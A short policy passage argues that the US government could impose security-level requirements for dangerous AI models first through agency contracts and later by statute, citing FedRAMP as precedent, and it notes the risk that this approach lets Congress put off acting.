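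The government could use contracts first and a statute later. Agencies could start with SL3, fund the hardware for higher levels and train the people who will test it. Congress could then extend the requirement to every developer with a dangerous model, using the standards and assessors already in place. FedRAMP went from guidance to law in roughly this way. But contracts could also give Congress an excuse to do nothing, and a developer that never sold to the government could then secure an equally dangerous model however it liked.
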